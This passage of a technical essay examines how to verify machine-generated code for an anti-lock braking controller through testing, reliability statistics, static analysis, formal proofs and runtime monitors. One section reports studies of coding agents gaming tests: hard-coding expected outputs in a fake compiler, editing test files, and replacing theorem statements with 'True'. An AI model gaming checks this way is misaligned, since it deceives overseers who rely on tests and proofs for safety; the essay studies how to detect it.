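Full coverage can also miss a wrong value. Suppose the program should let its estimate of the car's speed fall by at most 10 cm/s per cycle, which corresponds to 10 m/s². Register a0 holds the old estimate and a1 the speed of the fastest wheel, both in centimetres per second:

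```
li    t1, 200         put the number 200 in t1
divu  t0, a0, t1      divide the old estimate by 200
sub   t0, a0, t0      subtract the result to get the lowest allowed value
bgeu  a1, t0, keep    if the wheel speed is at least that, keep it
mv    a1, t0          otherwise use the lowest allowed value
```

In one test, the old estimate is 2,000, the wheel speed is 1,995, and the expected result is 1,995. In another, the old estimate is the same, the wheel speed is 1,900, and the expected result is 1,990. Both tests pass. Together they execute every instruction and take the branch in both directions, and they satisfy MC/DC because the decision has only one condition.

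But the code subtracts 1/200 of the speed, which equals 10 only at about 2,000 cm/s. At 500 cm/s (18 km/h), it subtracts 2. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² from that speed, the car slows to 340 cm/s in a fifth of a second, while the estimated speed falls only to 460 cm/s. A freely rolling wheel then appears to have 26 percent slip, and the program releases its brake. A test at a second speed would have caught the error, but no coverage measure requires one.

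### How many failure-free hours are enough

Coverage doesn't show how often the program would fail on the road. To estimate that, engineers can run it in conditions that resemble real driving and count the failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model this by giving each cycle the same small probability of failure, p. If the program runs K cycles an hour, the failure rate r is Kp per hour, and the probability of t hours without a failure is:

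(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−rt)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, the test has to be so long that a program with rate r would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

The same rule applies to single events. All 3,000 stops on the track succeeded. If they were typical of real stops, they would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 stop in 1,000 fails. This result is weak, because if a million cars each made one hard stop a month, up to 12,000 stops a year could still fail.

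ISO 26262 has no target failure rate for software. Its ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ per hour is for random hardware failures, such as a transistor burning out, so it can serve only as a reference point for software. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing without failure, or about 34,000 years on one vehicle running day and night.

Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would appear after an average of 114 years. They also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

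Littlewood and Strigini used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer could start with more confidence because of other evidence, such as how the program was developed, but then most of the final confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test.

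Faster computers have made very long tests possible. If the braking program needs 0.3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, an emulator as fast as the car's processor can run it 33 times faster than real time. With 10,000 emulators, 3 × 10⁸ hours of simulated operation would take about five weeks, not counting the computation needed to simulate the car. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that such tests are feasible but argue that confidence then depends on whether the oracle and the rest of the test system are trustworthy. For example, if the simulated roads had no potholes, longer testing would not show how the program handles them.

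Standards bodies disagree about statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends it at the standard's strictest level. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because the people who wrote it had no confidence in the available methods.

### Hours from a fleet

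Cars on the road accumulate operating hours much faster than a laboratory does. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, reaches 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. Road use also exposes rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. In this fleet, such a fault would cause an error about every 44 days.

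Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, uses this to argue that software can be safe enough even if no test could prove it beforehand. Engineers fix faults that appear in service, so each fault can cause only a limited number of failures. If there are N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then:

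expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

In Bishop's aircraft example, there is one dangerous fault, one failure in 10 leads to a repair, and one in 1,000 causes an accident. If the fleet is grounded during each repair attempt, the formula gives at most 10 expected failures and 0.01 expected accidents. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, both figures roughly double.

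The result is less reassuring for brakes. If one loss of braking in ten caused an accident, the first calculation would give 1 accident instead of 0.01. Without source code, engineers might diagnose fewer failures, and halving p_fix doubles the number of accidents. The model assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which is hard to defend if the manufacturer regenerates the whole binary. Bishop acknowledges that early users could face a higher risk, and that standards and regulators did not accept this kind of argument at the time.

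Fleet data arrives after release, when the public has already been exposed to the risk, and an update can make it obsolete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If the manufacturer updated the million cars every month, each version would run for only 3 × 10⁷ hours. That is enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is ten times the yardstick.

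Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give earlier evidence partial weight when an assessor has good reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter are worth about 120 from summer. They left software updates to future work. For a regenerated binary, the manufacturer would first have to justify the belief that the new version is no worse, even though any of its instructions may have changed.

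The records also have to show which kind of error occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. They found that records which don't distinguish between unnecessary and missed interventions can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A brake log would similarly need to distinguish releases that should not have happened from releases that were missed.

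### Programs that fit the tests

A generator often writes a program, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. If it has access to test TC-341, which stops the front-left wheel's messages, it could write a binary that restores the pressure only at that wheel. The binary would pass the test but leave the other three wheels unprotected.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code by themselves. The 30 tasks ranged from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features separately. A hidden set tested the same features in combination without adding requirements, so a correct program should pass both.

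The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. In the most extreme case, an agent that had to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

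Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. A brake controller with the same weakness might handle slip and stale data correctly in separate tests, then fail when a wheel's data stopped arriving during a pressure release.

The gap between the two scores tended to grow with program size, although size predicted it only loosely. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines, which would include a braking program of 3,000 to 6,000 lines of C, and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better than those in the study, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, and one of the search procedures they tested is their own.

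A gap doesn't prove that an agent gamed the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not treat failure on hidden tests as sufficient evidence of gaming, since the agent may have found the task too hard. The brakes would be unsafe either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

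Another way to catch gaming is to inspect the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated openly. A language model that judged the solutions detected clear cases so well that hidden tests added little. But those solutions were readable source code, and hidden tests would matter more for a binary, where a table of stored answers could look like calibration data.

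Hidden tests need independent authors, as TC-341 does, and these authors should not see the visible tests either. As with Kirchner and Knoll's unit tests, the generator should not receive the details of any failure. Even a pass or fail result reveals information if the manufacturer keeps testing new programs. If a faulty program has a 1 percent chance of passing the hidden tests, and the manufacturer generates 100 faulty programs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. Engineers can reduce this risk by generating new random driving situations for each program.

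Hidden tests can also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 valid programs but only 83.3 percent of their hidden tests, mostly because it failed to reject invalid programs, the weakness that Jones found. A brake test suite with only plausible sensor readings would similarly leave the handling of implausible readings untested.

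The oracle needs the same independence as the tests, so a separate team should write the reference model. But a separate team doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. If the requirements leave out the exception for loose snow, the binary, the reference model and the hidden tests may all contain the same error. A track test on snow could reveal the longer stopping distance.

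## Static analysis and proof on machine code

A test runs a program on one set of inputs. Static analysis examines the program without running it and can cover every input, but it usually checks only general properties, such as whether the program can divide by zero. A proof can show that the program meets a specific requirement for every input. Both methods work on machine code because the instruction set defines what each instruction does.

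### Ranges instead of values

Abstract interpretation runs a program on approximate values, most simply a range for each register. Suppose the braking program uses a pressure reading to pick a calibration value from a table. Register a0 holds the address of the reading, which is one byte, and a1 holds the table's address, 80006000:

```
lbu   t0, 0(a0)      load the reading                  t0: 0 to 255
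srli  t0, t0, 4      shift right, dividing by 16       t0: 0 to 15
slli  t0, t0, 2      multiply by 4 bytes per entry     t0: 0 to 60
add   t0, t0, a1     add the table's address           t0: 80006000 to 8000603C
lw    t1, 0(t0)      load the four bytes found there
```

The last instruction reads four bytes, so it reaches 8000603F at most. If the table has 16 entries of four bytes, its last byte is at that address, and the analysis has shown that none of the 256 possible readings makes the program read past the end of the table. If the table had only 12 entries, the tool would report an error.

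When two paths meet, the tool merges their ranges. If a valve command is 1 on one path and 4 on the other, the merged range is 1 to 4, although 2 and 3 never occur. The ranges can therefore be too wide, but a correct tool never makes them too narrow. If it finds no error of a certain kind, the program has none, but an error it reports may be a false alarm.

In the slip routine with the two wrong bits, if v_ref and v_wheel each lie between 0 and 30,000 (0 to 300 km/h), their difference lies between −30,000 and 30,000. A tool that looks for negative numbers in unsigned divisions would report this division, and it would also report that the divisor can be zero. The alarm about zero is real, but the one about negative numbers is false if the program always uses the fastest wheel's speed as v_ref. The tool would raise it anyway, because separate ranges can't express that v_wheel never exceeds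 v_ref. Some tools also track such relations between registers, which takes more computing time.

The analysis also gives a range of addresses for every instruction that writes to memory. With these ranges, engineers can find which other instructions might overwrite a valve command after the code for SWR-87, the requirement on stale wheel-speed data, has set it to APPLY. They can also list the addresses that both the main loop and an interrupt routine use. If the tool can't narrow the address of a write, that instruction might overwrite any variable, and an engineer has to work out the range by hand.

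### Stack depth and running time

Each function call normally takes some stack memory by lowering the register sp. StackAnalyzer, a tool from the German company AbsInt, tracks the range of values sp can take along every chain of calls in a binary. If the main loop takes 64 bytes, the ABS function 96 and the slip function 32, the deepest chain needs 192 bytes. An interrupt can arrive at that point, so the tool adds the interrupt routine's 128 bytes, for a total of 320. If the designers reserved only 256 bytes, the program could overwrite neighbouring variables. Tests might miss the 320-byte peak because it occurs only when the interrupt arrives during the deepest call.

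AbsInt's aiT calculates an upper bound on a program's running time. Using a model of the processor, it first bounds the time for each block of instructions. Then it finds the largest possible value of

T = sum of (c_b × n_b) over all blocks b

where c_b is the maximum number of clock cycles that block b takes and n_b is the number of times it runs. The control-flow graph limits the combinations, since a block can run only as often as the program enters it. Suppose a loop handles the four wheels. The setup takes 30 cycles, and each pass takes 40 cycles plus either 60 to release the pressure or 25 to hold it. The bound is 30 + 4 × (40 + 60) = 430 cycles, or 4.3 microseconds at 100 MHz. If the program never releases all four brakes in the same cycle, the true maximum is lower, but a bound that is slightly too high does no harm when the deadline is 10 milliseconds.

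This calculation requires a limit on the number of passes through a loop. The tool can often find the limit when the program compares a counter with a constant. If the limit is read from memory, an engineer may have to supply it in an annotation. Computed jumps can also need annotations that list their possible targets, because the tool can't bound the time of code it hasn't found. Code that doesn't follow the usual compiler patterns could require more annotations.

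The generator could write the annotations itself. The file section that Engel and colleagues proposed already records where computed jumps lead, and it could also hold loop limits. But a wrong annotation is worse than a missing one, because it can make the tool report a maximum that is too low. If the loop could run 40 times instead of 4, the true maximum would be 4,030 cycles, and the tool would still report 430. Engineers should have the analyser prove each limit where it can. For the remaining loops, they could require the generator to add a counter that ends the loop after the stated number of passes.

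### A postcondition for the slip routine

To show that the program releases the brakes at the right moment, engineers need a formal specification. For a single routine, it consists of a precondition, which must hold when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. The slip routine should release the pressure only if v_wheel is at least 20 percent below v_ref. Without fractions, this becomes:

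- Precondition: 0 ≤ v_ref ≤ 30,000 and 0 ≤ v_wheel ≤ 30,000
- Postcondition: if the routine jumps to the release code, then v_ref > 0 and 5 × v_wheel ≤ 4 × v_ref

The postcondition needs the condition v_ref > 0 because both speeds are zero when the car stands still, and 5 × 0 ≤ 4 × 0 is true. Without this condition, the postcondition would allow the program to release the brakes of a stationary car, which is one of the faults in the original routine.

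A tool can check the postcondition by symbolic execution, which runs the routine on symbols instead of numbers. It starts with r for v_ref and w for v_wheel. After five instructions it has a formula for when the original routine releases the pressure. If r is not zero, this happens when

((r − w) × 1024 mod 2³²) / r ≥ 205

The tool passes this formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Here, the values of r and w must meet the precondition, cause a release and violate the postcondition. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the postcondition holds for every permitted input.

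The table shows counterexamples that a solver could return. The corrected routine uses signed division and a signed branch.

| Version | v_ref | v_wheel | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original routine | 1 | 2 | The program releases a wheel that turns faster than the estimate |
| Corrected routine with a limit of 204 instead of 205 | 2,000 | 1,601 | The program releases the pressure at 19.95 percent slip |
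| Corrected routine without the precondition | 1,000 | 4,194,804 | The multiplication overflows, and the program releases the pressure |
| Corrected routine with the precondition | None | None | Nothing |

The values a solver returns can be unrealistic. In the first row, the speeds are 0.01 and 0.02 km/h, and in the third the wheel turns at about 42,000 km/h. The third row also shows why the precondition matters. Other code in the program has to guarantee it, for example by rejecting impossible sensor readings, and engineers also have to prove that this code does so.

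The corrected routine satisfies the postcondition but would fail the reverse requirement, which is to release the pressure whenever slip is at least 20 percent. Rounding makes the routine do nothing at exactly 20 percent. Engineers could instead require a release at 21 percent or more. Without such a requirement, a routine that never released the pressure would pass. Djinnlang's uniqueness rule would reject the one-sided specification.

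The precondition allows about 900 million pairs of speeds. An emulator that executes 100 million instructions a second could try them all in 45 seconds, so this routine doesn't really need a solver. But a whole control cycle also depends on stored values, and ten more 16-bit variables would multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁶⁰. Symbolic execution is also limited, because each branch can double the number of paths, and forty branches in a row could produce about a trillion. Engineers therefore divide a large program into pieces, prove each piece separately and combine the results.

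### The model of the instruction set

A proof about machine code needs an exact description of each instruction. The official formal model of RISC-V is written in Sail, a language for defining instruction sets. *Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives its length as 14,000 lines, compared with 113,000 for the model of one version of Arm. Both models are complete enough to boot an operating system.

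Such detail makes proofs harder. In the Arm model, an instruction that adds 64 to the stack pointer involves 146 lines, because the same definition also covers subtraction, different privilege levels and status flags that this instruction discards. Islaris removes the irrelevant parts before the proof. The engineer supplies the instruction's bytes and any known facts, such as the processor's privilege level. Symbolic execution then runs the model, and a solver discards every branch that these facts rule out. This leaves a short record of the registers and memory that the instruction reads and writes.

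The engineer then uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove that these records satisfy a specification. Rocq's small kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. For RISC-V, the engineer can also prove that the shortened records agree with the full Sail model, so the shortening doesn't have to be trusted.

Sammler and colleagues verified short but difficult pieces of code, including one that operates a serial port by reading and writing hardware addresses, as a brake program might operate its valves. They assumed that only one thread runs at a time and left larger programs to future work.

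### Larger proofs by human experts

In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification. The code was about 9,000 lines long, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools. The proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013, members of the project removed most of that assumption for an ARM version of the kernel. Their tools translated the binary into logic, and solvers checked, function by function, that it behaved like the C. The braking program has no C code to compare its binary with, so engineers would have to write a reference version of every function before they could use this method.

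CompCert is a C compiler that its developers proved correct once, so that nobody has to check each binary against its source. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work, spread over five years. The theorem guarantees that if compilation succeeds, the assembly behaves as the C program does, unless the program does something that the C language leaves undefined. The theorem does not cover the assembler, so it would not rule out an assembler writing the bytes for divu where CompCert had produced div. If the C formula itself used unsigned numbers, CompCert would preserve the slip fault in the assembly.

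CompCert can produce RISC-V code. According to its website, quoted in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, its output runs about 20 percent slower than code from GCC 4, a standard compiler, at a high optimisation setting. A brake program that takes 0.3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle when compiled with GCC would therefore take about 0.36 milliseconds with CompCert.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, proved an embedded system's application, device drivers, compiler and processor correct together in Coq. The system switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network messages. They wrote its software in bedrock2, a small language with a verified RISC-V compiler. They wanted to exclude errors that arise when developers of neighbouring layers make slightly different assumptions.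 In a brake controller, for example, a device driver might deliver wheel speeds in hundredths of a km/h to a routine that expects centimetres per second.

A follow-up, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), verifies the software of a small server that changes one stored bit when it receives an authenticated message. Its theorem refers to machine language but to no programming language, so a reader doesn't have to trust a compiler or a separate verification tool. The theorem also includes a limit on how much memory the software can use. Both systems are embedded controllers like the braking program, but they have much simpler jobs.

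### Proofs by AI agents

Since the kernel of a proof assistant checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code proved that one stage of a compiler preserves a program's meaning. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours. Its template was the proof for a related stage, which had taken human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou gave guidance in English but wrote none of the proof. The theorem covers only programs that terminate, so it doesn't apply to the main loop of a brake controller, which runs indefinitely.

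Wang and colleagues describe a larger project, in which one expert directed many agents to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant. The Rocq code they moved was 149,038 lines long. The work took about six weeks, and the expert gave technical direction in only 3 of 1,071 interactions with the agents. The new version produces code for PC processors but not for RISC-V.

The proof closest to the braking program concerns xv6, a teaching kernel that compiles to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of the compiled file itself, so their theorem doesn't depend on the compiler, assembler or linker being correct. They combined the Sail model with their own models of memory, a disk, serial ports, interrupts and power failures. The proof covers eight cores running at once, with interrupts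 at any moment the hardware allows.

They handle this with separation logic, which tracks which code owns each register and memory location. A proof about a piece of code can rely on a memory location staying the same only while that code owns it. This would expose the interrupt fault described earlier, in which a pulse can arrive after the main loop reads a pulse count but before it reads a time. The interrupt routine writes both values, so the main loop can't own them across the two reads unless it blocks interrupts. Otherwise, nobody could prove that the two values always belong together.

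Claude Code wrote most of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long. The project took 102 days, and the researchers' prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one bug in the Sail model of RISC-V. A theorem based on the faulty part of that model could have been false for real processors.

At the same rate of about 183 lines per instruction, a proof of the braking program would need 5.5 million lines and take 350 days. This estimate is very rough. The 102 days include developing the method, and a brake controller has no file system and could run on one core. But the controller's calculations are probably harder to specify, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the C source of xv6 to work from.

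The theorem covers only safety properties, which rule out wrong behaviour but don't require the system to do anything. For example, when a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem excludes any other text but allows the system to print nothing. A similar theorem for the braking program would still hold if the program stopped sending valve commands, so engineers would have to prove separately that it sends each command within 10 milliseconds.

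### Assembly with proofs and no source code

In the xv6 project, people wrote the C code and a compiler produced the binary. In *evm.asm*, an experimental project, AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly, along with Lean proofs that the assembly meets its specification. The program is meant to execute Ethereum transactions, which use 256-bit numbers, so one addition takes 30 RISC-V instructions.

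A bitwise AND of two such numbers takes 17 instructions. The theorem about this code has a precondition that specifies which registers and memory locations hold the inputs, and a postcondition that the correct result replaces one of them. It also guarantees that the code finishes within 17 steps, and the bounds for separate pieces of code add up when developers join them. These bounds count instructions rather than time, but on a simple processor without caches, engineers could multiply them by the time of the slowest instruction to check a brake controller's deadline.

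The project is far from ready for a car. Its documentation advises against using it "for anything of value", and many parts of the larger program have tests but no proofs. The documentation is also inconsistent. A warning near the top calls the instruction definitions unvalidated, but a later passage describes proofs that connect them to the official Sail model.

*No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and a solver to translate existing PC binaries to the Arm instruction set AArch64. The tool cuts the program into snippets that contain no branches and assign each register at most once, and GPT-4 translates each snippet. Symbolic execution then produces a formula for every output of the old and new versions, and the solver Z3 looks for an input on which the two versions differ. If Z3 finds one, GPT-4 receives the result and tries again, up to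 five times.

Most snippets contain only one or two instructions, so each check is easy, and the tool can reuse a successful translation as a rule wherever the same pattern appears. Collecting 3,149 of these rules cost less than $130, and another 68 were written by hand where the model had failed. The solver doesn't check the reassembled program. Its correctness depends on the assumptions that snippets affect each other only through the recorded flow of data and control, and that the tool handles calls to outside libraries correctly. The tests covered 23 single-threaded programs.

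In a brake controller, an interrupt routine could violate the first of these assumptions by changing a value between two snippets. The method also needs a trusted original. It could check a binary against LLVM intermediate code from the same generator, but a binary that matched that code would also contain any mistakes in it.

### Whether proof makes source code unnecessary

zkSecurity argues that assembly and Lean proofs are the "final form" of software development. The article, by the developer of the Ethereum project, makes the case that RISC-V assembly is easier to reason about than C. Much of the work of verifying C goes into showing that the program never does something the language leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed number. RISC-V defines the result of every ordinary arithmetic instruction, including division by zero. The article also argues that an agent that writes assembly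 itself already knows how the code works, so it doesn't have to decipher a compiler's output.

The slip routine only partly supports this argument. RISC-V defines the result when v_ref is zero, but that result makes the original routine release the brakes. A proof rules this out only if its postcondition covers the case.

A specification can easily go wrong. In their first review of the translated definitions, Wang and colleagues found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one, because "True" is always provable. The researchers could find these errors by comparing the statements with CompCert's originals, but a new brake controller would have no original specification to compare with. The *evm.asm* developers have a related problem, because they wrote their own Lean version of the Ethereum rules. They acknowledge that using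 it to show that their program follows those rules would be circular, and they are looking for a specification from someone else.

People would therefore still have to read and maintain a specification of what the program should do. A forum post, *Proposal: Optimized Verified EVM Interpreters for ZK*, objects that formal languages are less accessible than ordinary programming languages and that assembly adds maintenance work. It proposes compilers that produce each binary with a proof that it matches its source. The Ethereum project's developers are reconsidering their approach and may return to a compiler because Pancake, a verified compiler, looks promising.

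Some companies already verify ordinary source code. In a talk about industrial uses of proof, Lean (2026) describes how the team behind Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt verifies Rust code as its engineers write it. Son Ho, a team member, says in the talk, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This approach would suit a brake manufacturer better, since engineers could review and change the source, and a verified compiler could preserve the proven properties in the binary.

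The xv6 proof weakened the objection that interrupts and hardware pose to machine-code proof, but it relies on its models of the devices. A brake manufacturer would need similar models of the wheel-speed inputs and valve drivers, and would probably have to write them from the chip maker's manual. If the manual listed 1 as the value that closes a valve, but the chip used 0, the brakes would fail despite a valid proof. Tests on the real ECU would reveal such a mistake quickly, though they might miss one that depends on rare timing.

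Road behaviour is harder to include in a proof. In the slip theorem, v_ref is the program's estimate of the car's speed, held in a register. If that estimate is too low because all four wheels are slipping, the routine can leave the pressure unchanged at a wheel that is about to lock and still satisfy its postcondition. Engineers could add a model of the car and tyres and prove that the error in v_ref stays within a limit, but that result would hold only on roads that match the model. The theorem also cannot show that 20 percent is the right slip limit. On loose snow, where a locked wheel can stop the car sooner, the program could meet its specification and still lengthen the stopping distance.

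## Limiting the harm of a fault that was not found

Tests and proofs can miss a dangerous fault in the braking program, so engineers also design the rest of the system to keep the car braking when the program is wrong. They can do this without understanding the binary. In a typical hydraulic modulator, springs hold the inlet valves open and the outlet valves shut, so cutting the current to the valves restores the driver's pressure at every wheel, and the car brakes without ABS. Deciding when to cut the current is hard, because doing so in a car with no fault can lock its wheels on ice.

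### A monitor on the valve commands

A monitor is a small program that checks each command from the generated program before it reaches the valves. Its developers write it from the safety requirements, without looking at the binary. It would be perhaps 300 instructions long, which is short enough to read in a few hours and to prove correct. It could also record the commands that led to each intervention.

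The simplest check is whether each command falls within a permitted range. If the program requests a pressure for each wheel, that pressure should lie between zero and the driver's own pressure while only ABS is active, since ABS typically doesn't add braking. This check stops a command to brake a wheel harder than the driver asked. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep the car on course, needs a wider range.

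A range check can't detect a wrongful release, because zero is a normal command for a slipping wheel. The monitor therefore also has to measure how long each release lasts. For example, a rule could say that no release may last more than 200 milliseconds (an illustrative figure) while the driver is pressing the pedal and the measured deceleration is below what the driver demands. If a release lasts longer, the monitor restores the driver's pressure at that wheel and blocks further releases there until the driver lifts off the pedal. The demand comes from the pedal position and the deceleration from an accelerometer, so the monitor doesn't depend on v_ref, the program's estimate of the car's speed.

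The slip routine with two wrong bits releases the brakes of a stationary car. This monitor would restore the driver's brake pressure after 200 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a faulty release at all four wheels would add 27.8 m/s × 0.2 s = 5.6 metres to a stop that normally takes 48 metres at 8 m/s².

Some faults would get past the rule. The interrupt fault, in which the program pairs an old pulse count with a new time, causes releases of only about a tenth of a second. A program that released the pressure for 190 milliseconds, restored it for 10 and then repeated the cycle would remove most of the braking without breaking the rule. So would a program that released the pressure for 150 milliseconds and then held it near zero. Engineers could limit the total time at reduced pressure in each second, but that would cause more false interventions. The rule also doesn't prevent a wheel from locking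 when the program fails to release the pressure.

### False interventions on ice

The deceleration condition does little to prevent false interventions. ABS acts when the driver demands more braking than the road can provide, so deceleration is below demand in nearly every genuine ABS stop. The monitor can therefore distinguish a normal release from a faulty one only by how long it lasts.

That length depends on grip, because it is road friction that speeds the wheel up again. If no brake pressure remains, the speed at the wheel's rim increases at a rate of

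a = μ × N × r² / I

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, N the load on the wheel, r its radius and I its moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in rotation. With N = 4,000 newtons, r = 0.3 metres and I = 1 kg m², the rate is 360μ m/s².

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a wheel has slowed to 10 m/s. The program releases the brake until the wheel reaches 18 m/s, or 10 percent slip, so the wheel has to gain 8 m/s:

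| Surface | μ | Wheel gains speed at | Length of release | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 288 m/s² | 28 ms | No action |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 72 m/s² | 111 ms | No action |
| Ice | 0.1 | 36 m/s² | 222 ms | False intervention |
| Wet ice | 0.05 | 18 m/s² | 444 ms | False intervention |

On ice, the monitor would restore the pressure just before the wheel recovered. The wheel could then lock, and if the front wheels locked, the driver could no longer steer. Loss of steering through locked wheels is also an ASIL D hazard, and Becker and colleagues require the brake system to prevent or minimise incorrect disabling of ABS.

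Even a small share of long releases would be a problem. If a wheel went through 20 releases in a stop on ice and each had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 200 milliseconds, that wheel would lose ABS in 64 percent of such stops. If a million cars each made ten of these stops a year, the wheel at a given position would lose ABS 6.4 million times a year across all the cars.

A limit of 500 milliseconds would avoid both false interventions in the table, but a real fault at 100 km/h could then add 13.9 metres to the stopping distance. Engineers could also vary the limit with grip, for example by setting it to 100 milliseconds if the car was slowing at more than 5 m/s² just before the release and 500 milliseconds otherwise. The monitor would have to use the deceleration from before the release because a faulty release at all four wheels reduces deceleration, which makes a dry road look like ice.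 This version would still intervene wrongly if the car braked on dry asphalt and then hit a patch of ice. It would also allow a fault present from the start of the stop to last the full 500 milliseconds.

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as how long a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. The system has to detect the fault and react within that interval. Becker and colleagues leave its length to be set from empirical data, analysis or engineering judgement. For this monitor, the most useful data would be release times measured in real cars on ice.

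### A simpler controller in reserve

False interventions would do less harm if the car kept some form of ABS afterwards. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, makes this possible by adding a simple, verified controller. The complex controller, here the generated program, normally operates the brakes. A decision module monitors the state of the car and switches to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Designers therefore have to work out in advance which states those are.

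A simple ABS controller might use cautious fixed limits and achieve 6 m/s² on a dry road instead of 8. A stop from 100 km/h would then take 64 metres instead of 48, but the driver could still steer. The simple controller has to run all the time and estimate the car's speed itself, because a fault in the generated program could make that program's v_ref wrong. After taking over, it should stay in control until a restart. Becker and colleagues similarly require a brake system to reset and pass its power-on self-test before it leaves a safe state.

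Simplex can handle any software fault that pushes the car towards the edge of the recoverable states, even one that nobody anticipated. It can't handle a fault that the decision module doesn't detect, or a wrong sensor reading that both controllers and the module use.

Engine controllers use a related arrangement called three-level monitoring, which German carmakers standardised for electronic throttles. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 is separate software that estimates the engine's torque and compares it with the permitted torque, so it can catch a calculation error in level 1. Level 3 checks that the processor can still calculate correctly. A separate chip sends the processor test questions and cuts power to the throttle if the answers are wrong or late. However, a permitted torque that is too high would pass all three levels.

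Becker and colleagues list three-level monitoring as a protection against faults in the logic that chooses between conflicting brake requests. Monitoring of this kind is harder to apply to braking than to an engine, because too much brake pressure can be as dangerous as too little, while reducing engine torque is usually a safe response.

### Watchdogs, lockstep and memory protection

If the generated program gets stuck in a loop, a monitor on the same core may never run. A watchdog is a hardware timer that resets the processor unless software restarts the timer in time. For a 10-millisecond loop, engineers might require the software to restart the timer every 8 to 12 milliseconds, which would also catch a loop that runs too fast. The watchdog checks only timing, so it would not catch a program that wrongly releases all four brakes on schedule. It could also miss a frozen main loop if an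 interrupt routine kept restarting the timer. The monitor should therefore restart the timer, and only after the main loop has completed all its steps in order.

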